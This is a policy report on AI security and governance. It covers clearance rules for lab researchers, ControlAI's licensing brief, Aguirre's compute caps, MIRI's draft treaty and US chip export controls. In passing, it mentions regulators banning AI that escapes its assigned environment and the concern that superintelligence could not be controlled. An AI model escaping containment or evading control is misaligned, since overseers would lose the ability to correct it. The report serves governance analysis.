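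Courts have rarely tested the born-secret rule. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge ordered it not to. A newspaper then published a letter with much of the same material, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

Mark and Scher expect a similar scheme for AI to face two legal obstacles. No agency now has the power to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to pass a law. Courts also presume that an order forbidding publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows that the harm would be "direct, immediate, and irreparable." In 1971 the government failed to meet this standard when it tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government could point to actual explosions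 as evidence of the hydrogen bomb's danger, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher judged that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI. A project run through defense contracts would largely avoid this problem, because its researchers would agree to secrecy when they took the job.

The weapons laboratories provide a precedent for restricting machines. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia run nuclear simulations on supercomputers that only cleared staff can use. Access depends on the data a machine handles rather than on its design. Livermore's largest machine, El Capitan, does classified work, while Tuolumne, a smaller one of the same design, is open to unclassified research. Manufacturers can sell the same processors to commercial customers. The data centers Aschenbrenner proposes would work in much the same way, but on a far larger scale and with model weights as the secret.

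### How many researchers a laboratory would lose

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, none of whom has a clearance, and every American citizen among them eventually gets one. The result then depends on how many are foreign nationals, which is hard to establish. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China. That figure is based on where people earned their undergraduate degrees, not where they work now, and some of them have since become American citizens. The table therefore covers two cases, one where a quarter of the staff are foreign nationals and one where half are.

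| Who needs a clearance | If 25% are foreign nationals | If 50% are foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 researchers | 250 excluded, 750 delayed | 500 excluded, 500 delayed |
| A core team of 300 | 75 excluded, 225 delayed | 150 excluded, 150 delayed |
| 60 people with access to the weights | 15 excluded, 45 delayed | 30 excluded, 30 delayed |

The team of 300 matches Aschenbrenner's "few hundred researchers." The group of 60 is an assumption consistent with his estimate that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

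At 243 days each, 750 people would wait a combined 500 years or so, and 45 people would wait about 30 years. These are upper limits on the time lost, because people could do other work while they waited and a laboratory could phase the rule in. The vetting system could probably handle the extra cases, since 750 is less than 1 percent of DCSA's backlog even on the lower count. Excluding the people who can never qualify would be a greater loss than the delays.

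Some foreign researchers might qualify under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, which lets agencies give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project. But agencies must have compelling reasons, so a laboratory could not rely on this exception for hundreds of staff. Naturalized citizens are eligible on the same terms as other Americans, but investigators look closely at relatives and property abroad, so their cases would probably take longer than average. A government could also exclude foreign nationals without any vetting scheme, as a US order did with one group of employees in June 2026.

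### Theft and disloyal insiders

The main argument for clearances is the risk of theft. Aschenbrenner thinks the methods for building models are worth even more than the model weights at this stage. He roughly estimates that American export controls make computing three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, while the secrets of leading American developers could be as valuable as having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. When he wrote, thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, and he claimed that there were almost no background checks.

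One advocate of clearances gives as his best example an engineer named Ding, whom American prosecutors charged with stealing AI code from Google. According to the indictment, Ding pasted source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. A clearance rule would have kept him out because he was a Chinese national. But software that blocked the copying would also have stopped him, and it would work against a disloyal American as well.

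Clearances have often failed to stop insiders. Edward Snowden had one when he took files from the National Security Agency, as did Jack Teixeira when he posted secret assessments of the war in Ukraine on the chat service Discord in 2023. Anne Neuberger, the agency's former chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that after Snowden it began to treat every employee as a possible risk and to require two people to approve sensitive actions. The vetting system is also a target. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million clearance files from the American government.

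The stronger case for government involvement therefore rests on the other security measures that come with clearances. The government can threaten leakers with prison, guard buildings and draw on its own intelligence agencies. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal the model weights despite a private company's best efforts if it made this its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the odds below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner does not name the expert, so readers cannot check the basis for the estimate.

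### Lost talent, secrecy and concentrated power

Researchers who fail to qualify could still do AI work elsewhere. Aschenbrenner writes that friends told him ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. If that is true, a rule that pushed Chinese-born scientists out of American laboratories would make ByteDance's recruiting easier. Many Americans might leave as well. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

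In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research but argues that the country is better off moving at 90 percent of its pace and keeping its lead than losing the whole lead to theft. He thinks the rule should bind every company, because none wants to slow down while its rivals don't. His argument assumes that strict security slows research by only about 10 percent and that weak security forfeits the entire lead. A laboratory that had to dismiss a quarter of its researchers could easily slow by more than that, and a rival that steals a method still needs time and chips to use it. His argument that gradual tightening would be less disruptive than a sudden crackdown later is more convincing.

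Secrecy would also keep out people who look for mistakes. University researchers could not examine a classified model or repeat its developer's safety tests, and employees who thought it dangerous would risk prison if they told a newspaper. Congress could still question officials in private, but its members would depend heavily on what those officials chose to show them.

A closed project would also give a few people a great deal of power. Aschenbrenner thinks private development is worse in this respect, because the head of a company might control a system more powerful than any weapon, whereas courts, elections and military tradition have restrained governments for centuries. But these restraints work less well when few people know what the government is doing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI mainly as a contest for national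 security is itself dangerous. It also argues that he gives too little thought to a pause in development and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

### A rule for weights and training code only

A narrower rule would meet many of these objections. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on weights, told AI Frontiers that putting a whole company in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested." Most staff never need to read the full model's weights. They can send the model questions and study its answers while the weights stay on a protected machine, so SL5 would affect only small groups. In the example above, the narrower rule would exclude 15 to 30 people instead of 250 to 500, and the others could continue to publish and change jobs freely.

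Training code is harder to separate. Researchers write and change it every day, so a rule that covered all of it would apply to much of the laboratory. A company could divide the code so that few people see all of it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make such compartmentalization their central principle. They also point out that a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal a method. Protecting methods as strictly as weights would therefore bring back many of the restrictions on travel and communication that the narrow rule was meant to avoid.

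Requiring clearances for everyone with access to a model's weights would not stop customers from copying some of its abilities. Once a developer puts a model online, outsiders can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models, and researchers have recovered parts of another OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo knew of no reliable defense in 2025.

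## Proposals to license data centers and cap computing power

Vetting a laboratory's staff cannot stop outsiders from copying its model through distillation, but they still need chips to train the copy. Three proposals would regulate large-scale computing, whoever does it. The campaign group ControlAI would license big data centers and training runs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would cap the computing used to train and run any AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, is the strictest. It would halt most advanced training worldwide, possibly for decades.

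All three aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at every intellectual task. Their supporters think that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one could lead to human extinction. The case for the harshest rules depends on how likely that outcome is, and experts disagree about this.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief, proposes turning the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have opened into regulators with legal powers. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took, and would have to explain how it would manage the risks and shut the model down. Cloud providers and data centers operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, requiring them to track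 their hardware and check their customers' identities. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability.

The brief would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its assigned environment, improves other AI systems or lacks a convincing safety case. These bans would apply even below the thresholds. Read literally, the ban on AI that improves other AI would cover much more than superintelligence, because developers already use models to write code. The regulator could revoke an offender's licenses, delete its AI systems and prosecute it. The brief does not mention inspections, so it leaves open whether officials could enter a data center or read a developer's code.

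ControlAI wrote a second version for the United States under the same title. It proposes an independent agency outside the Commerce Department, funded by fees from the companies it regulates. The president would nominate its commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. A board could order the shutdown of dangerous models, but this version lists no other penalties. Its safety-case rule bars systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made," which is the reverse of what ControlAI presumably meant.

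### Aguirre's caps on training and running

Aguirre proposes two hard limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The total computation used to produce any AI output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would report models that exceed 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, so his cap would not have affected existing models.

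Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain that a model's compute total includes every computation that could have changed its output, going back through training. A distilled model's total therefore includes the training compute of the larger model it imitates as well as its own. In principle, this prevents developers from using distillation to evade a cap, but a regulator would have to know which model the developer had copied.

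The running limit is harder to interpret. Two customers' conversations with a chatbot do not affect each other, so the formal definition seems to count them separately. But the appendixes give the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation for a model in steady use. By that measure, a chatbot could reach the cap simply because many people use it.

Aguirre would enforce the caps mainly through the chips. A chip would perform a set amount of work and then stop until a remote "governor" renewed its permission. In his example, this applies to any cluster of fast-linked chips capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. The governor would be the chip's seller by default, though several parties could share the role. It would receive usage data but would not see the model or its training data, so the scheme has no conventional inspectors.

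The United States would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, a US agency would register all runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States would then negotiate with China and other chipmaking countries to create an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would receive reports directly from chips and could raise or lower the caps.

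National authorities would also have to approve a safety plan before anyone trained a system that was highly capable, general and autonomous, and a safety case before anyone released it. Everyone responsible for such a system would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had not been careless. Executives who were grossly negligent would be personally liable and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a dangerous project to stop.

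### The MIRI draft treaty

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues do the same in more detail. Their treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, but smaller ones would not. People could continue to use existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights.

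The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. The owner would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Before a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. In declared data centers, officials could station inspectors permanently, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

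The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of undeclared sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must authorize each one unanimously, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both would therefore rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, as the draft encourages them to do.

The council could require a violator to give up its hardware, or call for sanctions, but these decisions would also need both members' consent. Each country would set penalties for its own citizens and companies. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of any country that was building superintelligence, and the council would review the attack afterward. To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

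### What the thresholds mean in chips

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so ControlAI's compute licence would begin at about 100 chips. Aguirre's reporting threshold corresponds to about 1,000 chips, and his cap for running AI systems corresponds to about 100,000. If chips train at 40 percent of full speed, 100 of them perform 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s and take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. The same calculation gives the other times.

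| H100 chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times because they assume 50 percent utilization and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. By their calculation, 100 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. Sixteen chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. This explains the choice of 16, since someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could do small experiments but would find a banned run impractically slow.

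ControlAI's two thresholds are less closely matched. A company would need about 3,200 H100s to finish a 10^25 FLOP run in three months, but the compute licence starts at 100. The low threshold would make it harder to split a large run across smaller sites, but it would also cover many operators who could not train a frontier model alone.

### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A fixed cap on computing power becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP after five years to do what would take 243 times as much today. With a sixfold improvement each year, the factor would be about 7,800. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fit under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years at the slower rate and about two and a half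 years at the faster one.

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computing by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of improvement. A regulator might get no warning of the next such advance. Keep the Future Human cites a slower rate of 2.5 times a year, measured in image recognition, but still concedes that a cap would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems improved that quickly.

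Some critics conclude that governments should not regulate AI by computing power. In 2023 the AI researcher François Chollet compared such caps to limits on the size of databases or the number of transistors in a device, and said, "It's pointless and it won't age well." He would regulate reckless uses and monopolies instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to apply frontier rules to companies based on measures such as their annual spending on AI research or computing. A large developer would remain covered even if it learned to train its models cheaply, but a small company with a much better algorithm might not be covered.

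MIRI's draft treaty would try to stop algorithms from improving. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview and monitor. An American law to carry this out would face the constitutional obstacles that Mark and Scher describe for classifying AI research. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But their figures imply that without the restriction, the cap would fail within a few years.

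### What a lower cap would do to ordinary users

A regulator could instead keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve. At threefold annual progress, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would fall below a single H100 after two and a half years. The threshold for approving training runs would drop from 10^22 FLOP to about 4 × 10^19 after five years. The best gaming graphics cards are probably at least a tenth as fast as an H100, so one of them could finish a run of that size in about 12 days. At sixfold progress, the threshold would be lower still, and a run of that size would take nine hours. The regulator would then have to monitor people's home computers or accept that they could train models it had once thought needed supervision.

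Falling hardware prices would make matters worse. Keep the Future Human cites a study that found the cost of a given level of performance dropping by about 30 percent a year. If that continued, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $84,000 in 2030, which many more small firms and hobbyists could afford.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is another reason they want to restrict research. Under their proposed treaty, people who only use chatbots would notice little at first, because existing models could stay in service, but they would miss out on the better models that would otherwise have followed.

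Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a blog post defending a different American-Chinese scheme called Plan A, presents home computers as a smaller concern. Phones and laptops work together so inefficiently that, by Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and laptops in the world. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, Plan A would cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. The estimate applies only to models that need frontier amounts of computing. Better algorithms would reduce the share of devices needed, and a cap as low as MIRI's would also restrict much smaller training runs.

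### Training over several sites and the use of finished models

A developer could try to evade a limit on clusters by spreading its chips across many sites. If ControlAI's threshold applies to each site separately, which the brief leaves unclear, 33 sites with 99 chips each could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three months without a compute licence. The developer would still need a training licence, but no data center would have to report the work. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and count chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are. But the researchers expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to locate, and twenty groups of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months at 40 percent utilization.

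Slow connections between distant sites make decentralized training inefficient. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. That is far below a cap set near the frontier, as Aguirre's was when he proposed it. MIRI's cap leaves a much narrower margin. If a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP, 0.1 percent of it is 10^23, ten times the level at which the treaty requires approval.

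Limits on training also do not cover the computing used to run models. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it is given more time, an approach popularized by OpenAI's "o-series" models. It could also help design its successor. Aguirre's speed limit addresses this gap directly. ControlAI's compute licence covers data centers that run models as well as those that train them, but it does not limit how much computing they use to run models.

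MIRI's draft is mainly meant to ensure that chips reserved for running old models cannot train new ones. Chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could require slow cables between them. Checking what a running model was working on would be far harder. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged this gap tolerable because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Their judgment predates the models of 2026. They also cite the gap as a reason not to wait, because once a model can do dangerous work, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones.

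### Chips already sold and countries that stay out

Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI disagree about whether software could bring existing chips under control. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version of his scheme, and points out that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that an owner can refuse an update and that a determined government could probably defeat the security of current chips. They expect chips secure enough for remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors to know where the chips physically are.

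Their treaty gives each country 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. An appendix gives a more realistic schedule, in which officials start with clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and reach those of 100 chips by day 100. Finding the smallest clusters would take two years. The deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would need to complete a banned run, so that officials find the fastest ones first. Officials would search using sales records, satellite pictures, power data and informants. Smuggled chips have no reliable paper trail, and the researchers estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

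The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. This seems achievable for very large data centers, which are hard to hide, but much less certain for the small clusters that would matter under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The proposals would pressure countries outside an agreement by withholding chips. Belfield (2024) suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no country should be able to import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its AI regulation. Aguirre would also restrict exports to nonmembers, and MIRI's draft adds sanctions and, ultimately, force. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up within about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere,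 they expect the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Withholding chips works only while the members control the supply, and China already makes some notable AI chips of its own. An agreement without China would therefore have little leverage over the members' strongest competitor. The threat of force also has a legal weakness, because the draft's promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression binds only the countries that sign it. The researchers acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

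### The economic cost and the power of inspectors

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead, but they do not estimate these losses. At the 2025 price, the chips in a data center with 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. The owner could still earn money by running old models if inspectors could verify the work, but otherwise the chips would sit idle. The cost therefore depends heavily on verification methods that the researchers describe as immature.

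They reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the sacrifice. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Most respondents put the risk lower, and anyone who agrees with them, or who doubts that the treaty would hold, has much less reason to accept decades without better models.

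Inspections could also reveal American training methods to China. Aschenbrenner wants to keep Chinese spies away from American training code, while MIRI's draft would admit Chinese inspectors to American data centers and require the technical body to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. Inspectors could not remove data from the site, but they could remember the methods they had read. Aguirre's scheme exposes less because the governor sees only usage data, but whoever holds that role could shut down a customer's computers by withholding permission.

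Supporters compare these controls to nuclear inspections, but chips have far more uses than uranium. Checking what a data center computes can reveal what its customers are doing, whereas a nuclear inspector can check that a power station is not diverting its fuel without learning anything about the homes that use its electricity. Astral Codex Ten prefers a comparison with addictive medicines, whose factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspection without the public living in a police state. The post guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated. The comparison is a weaker defense of MIRI's treaty, which would prohibit much of the research that Plan A would require companies to publish.

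Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They think uncontrolled development is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison assumes superintelligence is coming soon and someone could control it. If superintelligence is far off, the treaty would concentrate power without preventing anything. The council that decides when to end the halt would initially have two member countries, which could amend the treaty without any other country's consent.

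## US licensing of AI chip sales and remote use

No government has adopted a cap on computing power like Aguirre's or MIRI's. The largest restriction on AI hardware in force is a set of American export controls, which require a license to send advanced AI chips to China and more than forty other countries. Since November 2026, they have also required one when a foreign data center will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The controls affect who gets the hardware but do not limit what an American company may train on it.

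BIS has rewritten these rules repeatedly, often because companies had found legal ways around them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | BIS adds slower chips, dozens of countries and foreign branches of Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | The Diffusion Rule extends the licence requirement to the whole world |
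| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip in China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS repeals the Diffusion Rule and restricts remote use |

### From China to the whole world

In October 2022 BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The controls covered chips and chipmaking equipment, but not older kinds of chip. An AI chip needed a licence only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best products but exchanged data more slowly.

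A year later BIS replaced its test of data exchange speed with "performance density", which measures a chip's computing power relative to its area. The new test also covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from passing chips on to China. Companies now needed a licence wherever they operated if they had a headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

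The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and added a control on the weights of some AI models. Eighteen close allies formed the top tier and could import chips with few restrictions. Most other countries were in a middle tier, where BIS capped the total computing power each could import. China and the other embargoed countries were in the bottom tier.

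BIS measured these limits in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A customer in the middle tier could import 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a licence.

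A company that wanted to build larger data centers could ask BIS to approve it in advance as a "validated end user," under a program BIS had started in October 2024. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants had to provide details including the building's physical security, employees' access to it, the network, and plans for cybersecurity and monitoring. The Diffusion Rule split the program into a national status, for building in one country, and a universal status, for building in many. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American trade regulations, companies with universal status had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Companies with this status from allied countries could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the top tier of countries. In effect, the United States would have influenced where the world's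 large cloud companies built data centers.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS said the rule burdened industry, offended countries given second-tier status and "stifled American innovation" (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). The earlier controls on China stayed in force.

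The government did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule for another eighteen months. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned companies planning data centers that the administration or a later one could start enforcing it at any time. The law firm also found that officials were imposing many of the same security and customer checks through agreements with individual countries. A company could therefore face much of the rule's burden without its published limits to plan around.

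### How a company gets a licence

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 1,000 H200 chips to a Malaysian company's data center. Under the rules of November 2026, the sale goes through these steps:

1. The seller calculates the chip's TPP and looks up the product on the Commerce Department's control list. The H200 scores 15,832, the same as the H100, and needs a licence for controlled destinations.
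2. The seller checks the destination and the buyer. Malaysia is now a controlled destination, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. A buyer with a Chinese parent would need a licence in any country.
3. The seller finds out who will use the chips, including anyone who will rent time on them.
4. The seller looks for an exception. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes one for certain chips not used in data centers, which an exporter could send to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days. Most exceptions do not apply to the Malaysian sale.
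5. The seller applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, and states the order's total TPP, in this case about 15.8 million. CustomsMobile notes that BIS encourages applicants to attach a letter supporting the calculation.
6. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. For Malaysia, officials consider national security, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS.
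7. If BIS approves, it issues a licence, usually with conditions, and the seller may ship.

The export regulations give officials 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for certain information. If officials do not respond, the seller still may not ship. A rejected applicant can appeal to the head of BIS. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review, so appeals are handled largely within the agency that refused the licence.

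The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the standard of review. BIS may presume that it will refuse, presume that it will approve, or decide case by case. In 2024, for certain controlled uses, it presumed refusal for companies from China and approval for those from the United States and close allies. Case-by-case review is the least predictable for applicants, and BIS chose it for the five countries it added in 2026 and for H200 sales to China.

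### Licences for the H200 in China

President Trump decided in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips. The Federal Register (2026) published the conditions the following January. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

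An outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the testing must take place in the United States, and no company from China or another embargoed country may control the laboratory. The laboratory may test a sample it selects from each batch. The test can confirm that Nvidia is shipping the chip it described, but not how the buyer will use it.

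The US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data cited in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a compilation of news reports. That is enough to fill about nine data centers with 100,000 chips each. The figure counts approvals rather than deliveries. The article dates the first H200 licenses to the spring, so some of the approvals were probably for other chips.

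Bloomberg's Eastland reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under these licences and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

### Renting what one cannot buy

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to export chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But it did not state whether a data center was holding chips "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them, and its older guidance treated computing as a service outside export control. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers over the internet.

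Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a remedy that same month in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud companies would run know-your-customer checks, as banks already do, on customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. The government would set and update the threshold, and the companies would keep records and report high-risk customers.

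Egan and Heim saw renting chips as easier to control than selling them. A government has little power over a chip once it leaves the country, while a cloud company can limit a customer's use and cut off access at any time. Under their scheme, the government would also learn about very large training runs at home, which it cannot do through export controls. Customers could avoid the scheme by using a provider in a country without one, so Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt it too.

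In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the identity checks came from an order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. The department had not adopted the rule by the time Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

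When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned chip suppliers to treat a data center that trained models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible military use. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS also threatened to blacklist foreign companies whose training work could support weapons programs or military intelligence. The legal status of ordinary commercial renting of computing power remained unclear, and the practice continued.

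### What the November 2026 rule adds

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The rule replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout, as a presidential order requires, but applies to much the same chips as before.

The rule mainly requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s or H200s, and it applies to the computing power these companies can use, not the size of the data center. Several data centers count as one if they share work over a network. The rule also covers indirect use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if someone else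 will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

Suppliers must obtain records of the checks a data center makes on its customers, even though the suppliers have no direct dealings with those customers. The records must show whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. This is meant to catch Chinese companies that rent through a foreign subsidiary or a newly separated firm.

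The licence requirement continues to apply after the sale. If a data center in Japan buys 2,000 H200s, without a licence, to serve Japanese companies, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, it needs a licence even though the chips stay where they are, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The supplier must warn the operator of this at the time of sale. Data centers that already rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies had 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they wished to continue.

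BIS made an exception for computing used only to recommend products or posts, if the supplier reports the arrangement. WilmerHale notes that the exception excludes any system that generates new content, so a Chinese retailer could use rented chips to rank its products but not to run a chatbot.

Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher there. American companies can still receive chips in these countries without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that sales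 to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for preapproved organizations.

The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their chip designs manufactured abroad. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from an outside manufacturer is a controlled data-center chip, and it removed some of the ways to prove otherwise when the designer comes from China or one of the five countries. The manufacturing rules also affect friendly countries, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that BIS has not already approved.

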